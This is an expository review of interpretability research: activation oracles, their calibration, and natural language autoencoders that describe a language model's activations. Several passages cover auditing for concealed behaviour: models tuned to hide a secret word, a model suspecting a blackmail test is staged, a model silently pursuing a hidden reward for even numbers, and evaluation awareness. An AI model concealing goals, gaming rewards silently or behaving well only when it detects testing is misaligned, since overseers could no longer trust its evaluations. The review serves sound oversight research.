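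Other systems do respond to edits. Penaloza, Gouvert and colleagues (2024), in *TEARS*, aligned the embeddings of text summaries with a recommender's user vectors and reported that simulated edits changed the recommendations as intended. Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, took a similar approach but used profiles written from film trailers, product photos and music clips, without the titles. They had a language model add one missing genre to a profile or remove one already there, then measured the change in that genre's share of the top 20 films. The share generally rose after additions and fell after removals, by more than in *TEARS*.

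This control reduces accuracy by amounts that vary a lot. NDCG fell from 0.515 to 0.496 with one recommender on MovieLens, and from 0.452 to 0.327 with another on a music dataset. The second drop is hard to reconcile with the authors' description of the loss as modest.

Öncel and colleagues also rewrote profiles to say that the user disliked a genre. This consistently reduced the genre's share of the recommendations only when the model had been trained on profiles that included dislikes. A model trained only on likes may respond to the word "horror" in much the same way whether the user loves or hates it, so adding "no horror" to a profile might increase the number of horror recommendations.

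Even when an edit works, it shows only that the recommender uses the text. A system could respond perfectly to edits of a profile that was wrong about the user from the start. Different tests are needed for the two questions:

| Test | Does the profile fit the person? | Does it fit what the recommender computes? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask users to rate their own profiles | Direct evidence | No evidence |
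| Rank films from the profile and compare with new ratings by the user | Good evidence | Indirect evidence |
| Rank films from the profile and compare with predicted ratings | Only if the predictions are right | Direct evidence |
| Move the user's vector and generate a new profile | No evidence | Shows whether the profile follows the vector |
| Edit the profile and watch the recommendations | No evidence | Shows whether the recommender uses the text |

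Sguerra, Lee and Epure (2025), in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, asked listeners to rate profiles that language models had written from the listeners' own histories. They also examined whether people with mainstream or varied tastes identified with their profiles more than others did, and whether the genre and country of the music made a difference. A high rating can be misleading, because people tend to accept general statements, such as that they love strong melodies, as true of themselves. Asking each listener to rate a stranger's profile as well would show how much of the rating comes from statements that fit everyone.

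## Question answering about a language model's activations

A film or user vector comes from another system, so a language model needs an adapter to translate it. An activation comes from a language model, and a copy of that model can read it without one. Correct answers to train on are no easier to find, though, because nobody knows everything an activation contains.

### Activations from text with a known property

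In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) control the text that the model processes. They begin a conversation with an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, so they know one important thing about how the model should behave afterwards. They record the model's activations and pair them with a question about the instruction and the correct answer. A commercial language model wrote the instructions, questions and answers, and the dataset has 16,732 questions.

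*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reprints one of the examples. A user asks the model to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics in its next response, and the model agrees. The user's next message only asks whether there is a thought-provoking idea the model would like to discuss. The training question is how the assistant engages the user, and the target answer is that it presents logical paradoxes involving quantum mechanics, "sparking curiosity and deeper inquiry".

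For some of the examples, Pan and colleagues leave out the activations recorded over the instruction, because the reading model could otherwise learn to recover the instruction's words and answer from them. Each position in a transformer can use information from earlier positions, so the activations over the user's second message may still contain information about the quantum paradox, even though that message doesn't mention it.

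The reading model is a copy of the target model, the model under study. Pan and colleagues take activations from layer 15 of the target, write them into the copy at its first layer, and fine-tune the copy to answer questions about them.

These training answers have the same weakness as the film descriptions that PaLM 2-L wrote from titles. They contain information from the instruction that may not be in the activations. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) criticise the dataset for this in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. Many of its questions are about details of a complicated prompt that later activations probably don't preserve, so training may reward guessing.

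### One activation through an oracle

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models on a broader mixture of questions and tested them on tasks unlike their training. They call such a model an activation oracle. Suppose the target is Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers, and the text is a film review. A program runs the review through the target and saves the activations v at layer 18 for three of its tokens. It then gives the oracle this prompt:

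Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?

The three question marks after the colon are placeholders, one for each saved activation. The oracle processes the prompt normally through its first two layers. At each placeholder, the program then replaces the oracle's own activation h with

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

For example, let h be (3, 4), which has length 5, and let v be (−80, 60), which has length 100. Dividing v by its length gives (−0.8, 0.6), multiplying by 5 gives (−4, 3), and adding h gives h′ = (−1, 7). The remaining layers then run as usual, and the oracle generates its answer.

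The result would be the same if v were a hundred times shorter. The rescaling lets the oracle accept vectors of very different lengths, but it also discards the length, so the oracle receives only the direction of each activation.

Pan and colleagues had overwritten h instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried overwriting it after the second layer, the activations at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold in length during training. Adding a rescaled vector solved the problem.

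ELM's adapter had to change the number of entries in a film vector and learn what the directions in the film space meant. A copy of the target model needs neither step to read the target's activations. Its own activations have the same number of entries, and because its weights start out identical to the target's, the two models share the same axes, even though these are as arbitrary as those of the film space.

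An activation from layer 18 still enters the copy after layer 2, where such vectors don't normally occur, so the copy has to be trained to interpret them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who insert activations in place of a token embedding, report that an untrained copy produced nonsensical descriptions. In informal experiments, they also found that an adapter, a small learned map in front of the copy, improved results slightly. An adapter is therefore unnecessary here, though it may help a little.

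For the three open models, Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle with LoRA, which keeps the model's weights fixed and learns a small correction, as ctELM does. The same model can therefore serve as both target and oracle, with the correction switched off to collect activations and on to answer questions about them. Training took about 10 hours on one GPU for Qwen3-8B.

### A million examples

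The training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

- 600,000 ask the oracle to predict the tokens just before or just after the saved activations, in text from web pages and chats.
- 336,000 are yes-or-no questions built from seven existing datasets, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true.
- 64,000 come from Pan and colleagues' dataset.

The answers to the prediction examples come from the surrounding text, so researchers can make as many examples as they like without writing answers. For two thirds of the yes-or-no questions, the oracle receives only one activation, because with activations from every token it could often reconstruct the text and answer from the words.

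Karvonen and colleagues compared the model trained on the full mixture with three simpler versions. The first was a copy of the target model with no further training, as in the earlier method Patchscopes. The second was trained only on Pan and colleagues' questions, and the third on those and the yes-or-no questions. The model trained on the full mixture scored highest in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and test, and was within the margin of error of the best score in the other two.

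Part of the gain came from the variety of the training data. Qwen3-8B was trained on two different sets of 400,000 examples, one with only questions and one with 60 per cent of its examples devoted to predicting nearby text. The model trained on the mixed set did better on most tests, even though it saw far fewer questions. Training on the full million examples gave better results still.

More training on prediction doesn't always improve question answering. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained models on two and three million prediction examples before a round of question answering. In one test, these models ignored the question and tried to reproduce the preceding text.

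### Single activations, sequences and differences

In the hardest tests, the oracle must recover information that the target learned in fine-tuning but that is absent from the target's input. For one such test, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, with the facts shuffled so that a person's country or favourite food could not be guessed from their name. The target then processed only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", and the oracle had to name her favourite food or another fact about her. For the open models, the oracle's accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without training to about 14 per cent with the full training mixture. An oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent, but the training mixture made no reliable difference to its accuracy.

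These scores are low, given that the fine-tuned models themselves answered over 80 per cent of such questions correctly. But those models did little better than chance when the questions required a yes or no, so the facts may not be present in the activations in an easily usable form. The oracles were trained only on the original models, yet they recovered some facts from the fine-tuned ones, which suggests that light fine-tuning leaves the activation space largely intact.

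Another test uses copies of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. Given the activations from a whole prompt, the full oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, while the oracle trained only on Pan and colleagues' questions named it 4.4 per cent of the time. The second oracle's score rose to 21.6 per cent when it received only the activation from the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Choosing the right position therefore helped it about as much as the broader training would have.

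In most of the other tests, whole sequences worked better than single activations. Bauer and colleagues also got better results with more activations when they asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle's answers scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. They also report that hallucinations fell roughly in proportion to the number of activations supplied. Someone who doesn't yet know the secret can't test which position works best, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest using the full sequence by default.

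The vector can also be the difference between two models' activations. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat. They gave the original and the fine-tuned model the same harmless request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, then subtracted one model's activations from the other's for the first ten tokens. The part that comes from the joke should mostly cancel, leaving the effect of the fine-tuning. They gave these differences to the oracle and asked it to describe what was happening in the text.

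The oracle had never been trained on differences, but its answers helped an automated investigator identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as finance. The average score was 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the subject without noticing that the advice was harmful. Most of these models behaved normally outside their subject, so a higher score may not have been possible.

The rescaling step makes a minute difference between two models reach the oracle at the same strength as a large one, so the oracle may describe the kind of change but cannot indicate its size. Even if a fine-tune had changed almost nothing, the oracle would probably still describe something.

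### How a question supplies its own answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained question-answering oracles for Claude Opus 4.6, using Pan and colleagues' dataset. Simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered scores by up to 10 per cent. They compare "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" Both seem to ask for the same information, but the second contains a possible answer.

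An idealised calculation shows how much this can matter. Let a be a possible answer, q the question and v the activation. By Bayes' rule,

p(a | q, v) ∝ p(a | q) · p(v | a, q)

The probability of an answer depends on how likely it seems from the question alone and how well the activation fits it. Suppose the activation is twice as likely if the assistant acted out of ethical concern as otherwise. If a yes-or-no question alone makes "ethical concern" 70 per cent likely, the activation raises this to 82 per cent. If an open question makes it 20 per cent likely, the same activation raises it to only 33 per cent. An oracle that gives its most probable answer would say yes to the first question and probably give another reason for the second.

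If the activation contains nothing relevant, it doesn't favor any answer, and the oracle relies on the question alone. It can still reply fluently, because language models are good at continuing from a cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to unprompted descriptions. For example, an unprompted statement that the model represents its user as a Russian speaker is stronger evidence than a "yes" to a question about Russian.

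Their oracles also invented details that the question didn't suggest. One oracle, asked about a response to a request for ways to bypass electronic locks, claimed that users choose the string "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find such inventions harder to recognise in an oracle's answers than in unprompted descriptions, because an oracle can build them around the question. They used a single narrow dataset, which they say probably made both problems worse, so the 10 per cent shift may not apply to oracles with broader training.

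Those oracles are also sensitive to the form of a question. Bauer and colleagues found that the Qwen oracles often answer "No" to yes-or-no questions regardless of content. On a test of whether a model was flattering its user, the original oracle got only 50 per cent right, no better than chance. But ranking the cases by the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" still put a positive case above a negative one 83 per cent of the time. The oracle's scores had responded to the activations, but its strong bias towards "No" hid this in its answers.

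Researchers can reduce these effects by varying the question. *Activation Oracles* does this for its new yes-or-no datasets, where each example comes with three randomly chosen wordings. But for the secret-word tests, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions per test and reported results for the one that did better on a separate set of prompts, so those results reflect a favourable wording. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then asking again with the two options reversed and averaging the scores. Averaging removes any preference for the option that comes last, but both versions of the question still assume that the model has such a belief.

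Better training questions should also help. Bauer and colleagues had a language model split a target model's written reasoning into two parts and write a question about the second. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. On their tests, where 0 is chance, replacing Pan and colleagues' dataset with these questions raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.310. Further changes, such as supplying activations from five neighbouring layers, raised it to 0.435. Bauer and colleagues still call the gains in capability marginal and say the oracles hallucinate frequently.

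### Five ways to measure confidence

Karvonen and colleagues call their oracles' lack of calibration an important limitation, because the oracles answer even when they have little evidence. A confidence score is calibrated if answers with a score of 80 per cent are right 80 per cent of the time. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways of producing confidence scores on the secret-word test.

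The test used four oracles, for Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. Combining 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the target and three questions for the oracle gave 6,000 cases per oracle. Each case has exactly one right answer, so no human or model has to judge the oracle's answer. The target never writes the right answer. Without the activations, the oracle's input would be the same for all 20 words, and it could be right at most one time in 20.

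The first measure in the table below is the expected calibration error. It sorts the answers into ten bins by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b of the n answers fall in bin b. Suppose 60 answers out of 100 have a confidence of 0.9 and 45 of them are right, while the other 40 have a confidence of 0.3 and 12 are right. The first bin is off by 0.15 and the second is exact, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. The second measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An uninformative score gets 0.5. The table gives the lowest and highest values over the four oracles.

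| Source of the confidence score | Answers correct | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 0.22–0.43 | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.22–0.43 | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.22–0.43 | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of "very high" among five confidence labels | 0.22–0.43 | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
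| Probability of the best of the 20 candidate words | 0.53–0.65 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The confidence score that an oracle writes is useless for judging whether its answer is right. One Gemma oracle wrote "100" in almost every case, and the largest Qwen oracle gave higher scores on average to wrong answers than to right ones. For two questions about a model that hid the word "blue", the oracle wrote 100 per cent for both its right answer to the first and its wrong answer to the second. When Torrielli and colleagues instead sampled 20 answers to each question, 75 per cent gave the right answer to the first, while the most common wrong answer to the second made up only 10 per cent.

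The last method is the best at separating right answers from wrong ones, and it also raises accuracy. It scores each of the 20 possible words as the answer instead of letting the oracle write freely. Almost every wrong answer in free text named none of the 20 words. The oracle wrote "secret", "password" or "yes", often copying a word from the question. In a third to a half of these cases, the right word had the highest score of the 20. Even when none of 20 sampled answers named the secret word, this method found it about one time in four, compared with one in 20 for guessing. So information from the activation had influenced the oracle's probabilities without appearing in any of those answers. However, this method needs a list of candidates, which someone looking for an unknown objective doesn't have.

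Bauer and colleagues had already used agreement as a filter on the secret-word test, where their oracle was right 46.6 per cent of the time. They sampled ten answers per case and kept a case only if at least eight agreed. Only 19.4 per cent of cases passed the filter, and the oracle was right on 94.3 per cent of those. By these figures, the filter discards about three fifths of the right answers along with nearly all of the wrong ones.

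### What a calibrated score can repair

With a calibrated score, an auditor could set aside weak answers, choose how many errors to accept, and check the most confident claims first. Torrielli and colleagues consider a good ordering of answers more important than an exact probability when the correct answer is unknown. Token probability and agreement both provide a good ordering without labelled examples.

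A confidence score can't recover information that the oracle failed to extract, and low confidence may only mean that the activations came from the wrong layer. The largest Qwen oracle was 6 per cent accurate with activations from halfway through the target model's layers and 41 per cent accurate with those from three quarters of the way through. For three of the four oracles, Torrielli and colleagues chose the layer by testing which one best revealed known secret words. An auditor who used that layer to look for other kinds of secrets would be assuming that it was also the best one for them.

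Calibration may not carry over to new secrets. On Qwen3-8B, Torrielli and colleagues used labelled cases to rescale the token probabilities. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell to about 0.02 when the test cases involved the same secret words as the labelled ones, but was about 0.13 with new words. The new secrets were still single words in the same game, and a hidden motive or a reason for refusing a request would differ much more from the labelled cases.

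A score can also be perfectly calibrated without depending on the activation. Suppose a model's refusals come from ethical concern 70 per cent of the time. An oracle that answers "ethical concern" with 70 per cent confidence for every vector has an ECE of 0. Its AUROC of 0.5 reveals the problem on a test with known answers, but an auditor with only one refusal to explain sees a plausible reason and a plausible confidence, and can't tell from them that the oracle would give the same answer for any activation.

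## Descriptions trained to reconstruct the vector

An activation oracle learns from questions with known answers, which limits its training to properties that researchers can already label. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic avoid this limit by scoring a description on how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it. They call the two models together a natural language autoencoder (NLA). An autoencoder compresses its input and then restores it, and an NLA's compressed form is a few short paragraphs of English.

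### From an activation to text and back

The method uses three copies of one language model. The target stays unchanged and supplies an activation h from one layer at one token. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt to explain a vector, with h in place of one token's embedding, and writes a description z. The reconstructor receives only z. It consists of the model's layers up to the one that h came from, plus a small learned map that turns the activation at its last token into a guess at h, written ĥ(z). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1, so the description can't convey its original length.

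Training minimises the average squared error

L = E ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

over many activations and descriptions. The usual way to report the result is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Let h be (0.6, 0.8) and ĥ be (0.8, 0.6), so that the squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If that error is typical, and activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.4 from h̄, the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.4 = 0.8.

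The same two vectors had a cosine of 0.96 in the example of ELM's semantic consistency. For vectors of length 1, the squared error equals 2 − 2cos(h, ĥ), so cosine and FVE measure nearly the same thing. But FVE also compares the error with a baseline, the average squared distance from h̄. A cosine of 0.9 means a squared error of 0.2, which gives an FVE of 0.75 if the baseline is 0.8 and an FVE of 0 if it is 0.2. ELM's score of 0.91 for film descriptions has no such baseline.

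Tennenholtz and colleagues computed semantic consistency after training, using the encoder that had made the film vectors. They also proposed it as a reward but reported no results from training with it. In an NLA, reconstruction is the training target. No ready-made encoder turns a description of an activation back into that activation, so the reconstructor has to learn to do this while the verbaliser learns to write the descriptions.

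### Regression for one model, rewards for the other

Once the verbaliser has written a description, training the reconstructor is ordinary regression, with the text as input and h as the target. The reconstructor's output changes smoothly with its weights, so the gradient of the squared error shows how to adjust each one.

The verbaliser's weights affect the error only through the words it picks. A small change to a weight may raise the probability of "rabbit" from 0.30 to 0.31, but the text still contains either "rabbit" or some other word, so no gradient can pass back through the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning, with −‖h − ĥ(z)‖² as the basic reward. In their version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation. If four descriptions have squared errors of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45, which average 0.30, training makes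 the first two more likely and the last less likely, and has little effect on the third. A further penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its starting point, which helps keep the text fluent.

The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. Two models trained together could develop a private code, using odd phrases for directions that no human reader would guess. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased finished descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop didn't grow over training, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. Condensing a description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but that also removes content.

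### The summaries that training starts from

Both models first learn from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and asked Claude what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" there. Claude listed the four or five features most useful for predicting the next words, and the last feature had to describe the final token. The verbaliser learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to compute the activations from the summaries. This stage gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. In early runs without the summaries, some descriptions became garbled even as the FVE rose.

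Like the film descriptions that PaLM 2-L wrote from titles, these summaries are guesses by a model that never saw the vector. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, tested how much the guesses matter by altering them. They trained NLAs for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, first adding to every summary a sentence that called for the destruction of Carthage. The sentence disappeared from the descriptions within the first 100 of about 780 rounds of reinforcement learning, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

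They then asked Claude to write false summaries. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, close to the 0.70 of a normal one, although over 99 per cent of its claims were still false. Reinforcement learning had removed a useless sentence, but it did little to replace false statements with true ones, so a high FVE doesn't by itself show that a description is true.

Much of the FVE may come from the last few words of the text. Bazzani and Mossing (*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026) trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64 on activations from Qwen3-8B, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that read activations from 12 neighbouring positions. Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, and it reached 0.67. Readers can find the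 most recent words in the text itself, without an NLA. A more interesting claim, such as that the model suspects a test, may account for so little of the variance that training hardly rewards it.

### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

If the reconstructor can turn text into activations, an experimenter can edit a description and see whether the target model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally continues with a line about hunger that ends in "rabbit". The NLA's description at the line break mentions a rabbit several times, before the model has written any of the second line.

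In that description, the researchers changed every "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". The reconstructor converted the original and the edited text into two vectors, and subtracting the first from the second gave an edit direction Δ. They then changed the target's activation at the line break to

h + α ‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

and let the model finish the couplet. With an activation of length 100 and an α of 0.5, the added vector has length 50, so this is a large push. Using the difference has the advantage that errors common to both reconstructions cancel.

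At an α of 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues count only about half of the attempts as successful, because some of the lines were incoherent, as in "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it reliably produced "mouse" in the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme planning.

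The experiment is good evidence that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that influence the model. It is weaker evidence about the verbaliser, because someone could have written both versions of the description by hand and obtained a direction in the same way. A useful control would make the same edit in a description of unrelated text about rabbits. If that direction changed the rhyme just as often, what the verbaliser found at the line break would have contributed little to the success.

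Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the added vector might also just promote the word "mouse". Their second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6's instructions contained a line of code that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of the activation at the end of the code and averaged the resulting edit directions. Adding the average made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did, and every answer was still a number.

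Neither "reward" nor "penalty" is a word for a number, so this result is harder to explain as the promotion of a word. But the behaviour is fragile. It changes with the size of the reward, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Signs that a model suspects a test

Safety tests are less informative if the model behaves well only because it recognises them. In one test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer and declined. It did not write that it suspected a test, but the NLA's descriptions included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

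Because nobody can check such a phrase directly against what the model believes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three changes that should raise or lower the model's suspicion. For each transcript, they took descriptions at 50 random tokens of the response and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grading model found a sign of it in any of the descriptions.

- They compared tests with real use. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the rate was 26 per cent on a well-known set of coding problems and 16 per cent on a test of destructive coding, but under 1 per cent in ordinary conversations with Claude.
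- They added or subtracted a steering vector for being tested. The rate rose or fell as expected on all six sets of tests.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

The results agree in direction, but the percentages depend on the choice of 50 tokens. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, it would flag about 5 per cent of transcripts with no awareness. In the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing. In the steering result, the verbaliser may simply have described the vector the researchers added, since they added it at every layer, including the one that supplies the NLA's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions.

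### Which claims are false

To measure confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims and check them against that text. According to the rates Zhang and Turner quote from this study, 64 per cent of claims about themes were right, compared with 28 per cent of claims about entities (such as named people) and 24 per cent of claims about details.

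False claims were usually somewhat related to the text. For example, the description for a passage about Korean historical records named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real Korean chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

Claims in the description at a text's final token were more often true when they also appeared in descriptions at earlier positions among the last ten tokens. This check makes sense because the theme of a passage changes little over ten tokens, while an invented quotation may differ each time. But it can't detect errors that the verbaliser repeats at every position regardless of the text, such as a stock phrase left over from the starting summaries.

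On average, deleting a true claim from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. The study covers only claims about the text. Claims about the model's suspicions or plans can't be checked against the text, and they may be less reliable than claims about themes.

Themes that recur across descriptions can still be useful. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the answer's language, such as Russian, well before the model began writing in it. The researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English but paired with answers left in the original language, and they later found such data.

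### Does training add false claims?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning. Two later studies of smaller open models found that it rose.

| Study | Target models | How it scores claims | Change during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude models | Counts claims that are verifiably false of the text | Roughly flat |
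| Zhang and Turner | Qwen2.5-7B | Scores each claim from 0 to 1, with 0 for nonsense | Average score fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent |
| Lek and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Apertus-v1.5-8B | Counts claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support | Share of such claims rose |

The last row comes from *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which uses two measures of confabulation. Assertion risk is the share of a description's checkable claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support. Token coverage is the share of the description's tokens that those claims take up. If a description makes five checkable claims and the text supports two, the assertion risk is 60 per cent. If the other three fill 45 of its 150 tokens, the token coverage is 30 per cent. These measures rose by up to 11 percentage points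 during training.

The measures differ in strictness. If a passage about a Korean court doesn't name the king, a description that names one makes an unsupported claim, even though the passage doesn't prove it false. As training makes descriptions more specific, unsupported claims could multiply while the number of provably false ones changes little. But a stricter definition can't easily explain Zhang and Turner's result, because their judge skipped claims it couldn't check and gave partial credit generously.

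The size of the target model may matter more. Lek and colleagues also scored the four open NLAs that Anthropic released. The assertion risk was 93 per cent for the NLA of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 83 per cent for the NLA of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, but 76 per cent for the NLAs of the two larger models, which have 27 and 70 billion parameters. There is therefore good evidence that confabulation grows in small open models, but the only evidence for Claude is Anthropic's flat rate. Scoring the same Claude checkpoints with both measures would settle whether the results differ because of the models or the definitions.

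Lek and colleagues report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between FVE and a "confabulation index", but these are weaker evidence about false claims than the index's name suggests. The index averages assertion risk and writing defects, each divided by its value at the start of reinforcement learning, so it would rise to 1.5 if the defects doubled and the risk stayed the same. By their figures, the defects roughly doubled or more, while the risk grew by less than a fifth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw the writing get worse in their own NLAs.

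The descriptions also became more useful even as they became less reliable. Lek and colleagues paired similar texts that differ in one fact, such as who lent a book to whom. They gave a judge the description of one text and a question with two possible answers. During training, the typical probability the judge assigned to the right answer rose from about 0.60–0.67 to 0.68–0.82, depending on the target model.

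One of their examples suggests how a false claim can help the reconstructor. The source text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gives three wrong names, with the surnames Ellis, Gellell and Ellzell. The last two share many letters with Grizzell, so they could help a reconstructor get closer to the activation, even though they would mislead a reader.

### Rewarding a description for what it rules out

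Lek and colleagues argue that the squared error also does not capture some useful information. For example, if an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), the description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of the four. But the remaining two still average to (0, 0), so the expected squared error of the reconstructor's best guess of length 1 is 2 with or without the description, and training would not reward the description.

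In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor uses the description to help remove noise from a noisy copy of the activation. In the example, suppose the true activation is (1, 0) and the noisy copy is (0.55, 0.5), with noise of standard deviation 0.6 on each coordinate. From the copy alone, the probability of (1, 0) is about 51 per cent and that of (0, 1) is about 44 per cent. Adding the word "horizontal" raises the probability of (1, 0) to about 96 per cent. The reward is higher when the description helps the reconstructor remove the noise, and is summed over many noise levels, from almost clean to almost pure noise.

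The table compares Flow-NLA with the ordinary method. "Accuracy" is how often a judge correctly classified the source text from the description alone, averaged over 12 tasks.

| Target and training | Assertion risk | Token coverage | Writing defects per description | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Anthropic's release | 92.6% | 74.8% | 2.45 | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary method, retrained | 83.7% | 68.3% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
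| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 54.7% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B, Anthropic's release | 83.1% | 67.5% | 1.78 | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B, ordinary method, retrained | 77.8% | 44.2% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 33.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, ordinary method, retrained | 81.3% | 41.5% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 38.9% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims than the ordinary method on all three targets, at about the same accuracy, but most of its claims still had no support in the text. Retraining the ordinary method also changed the scores a lot, and for Gemma, retraining lowered token coverage more than Flow-NLA then did.

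It is also unclear why the new reward helps. The example with four directions shows how the squared error can fail to reward a true and useful statement, but not why it would encourage invented names. Flow-NLA's reward still doesn't check claims against the source, and Lek and colleagues accept that it may favour unsupported wording. They also averaged the reconstructor's weights over recent training steps when scoring descriptions, and they caution against attributing the whole improvement to the new objective.

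### More input, and a judge at the end

Bazzani and Mossing kept the basic objective but gave the verbaliser more input. It receives the activations from 28 layers at the chosen position, plus a learned weighted average of earlier activations, whereas an ordinary NLA uses one activation from one layer. After 500 rounds of ordinary training, they added 50 in which Claude Opus 4.8 also rewarded accurate claims and penalised false ones.

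Some of their tests measure whether descriptions reveal things that the target model doesn't readily report. For example, a judge uses descriptions of activations from a text to infer an essay writer's native language or the period in which a book was written. Qwen3-8B itself was more accurate at these tasks when it read the ordinary NLA's descriptions than when it read the original text, under almost every wording of the question. The improved NLA did better than the ordinary one on most tests. Its final 50 rounds made its claims about the text substantially more accurate, but made it somewhat worse at detecting concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations.

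When the judge was part of training from the start, the descriptions became vague. For an announcement of a Korean-language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained with the judge throughout wrote "likely university setting". An NLA that wrote only such phrases would make few false claims but would be of little use to an auditor.

Scores on all the tests improved during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written and at naming a plausible method behind a mathematical answer that Qwen had given without written steps. Each description has at most 150 tokens, so space is limited. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information more useful for reconstructing the activation replaces less useful information.

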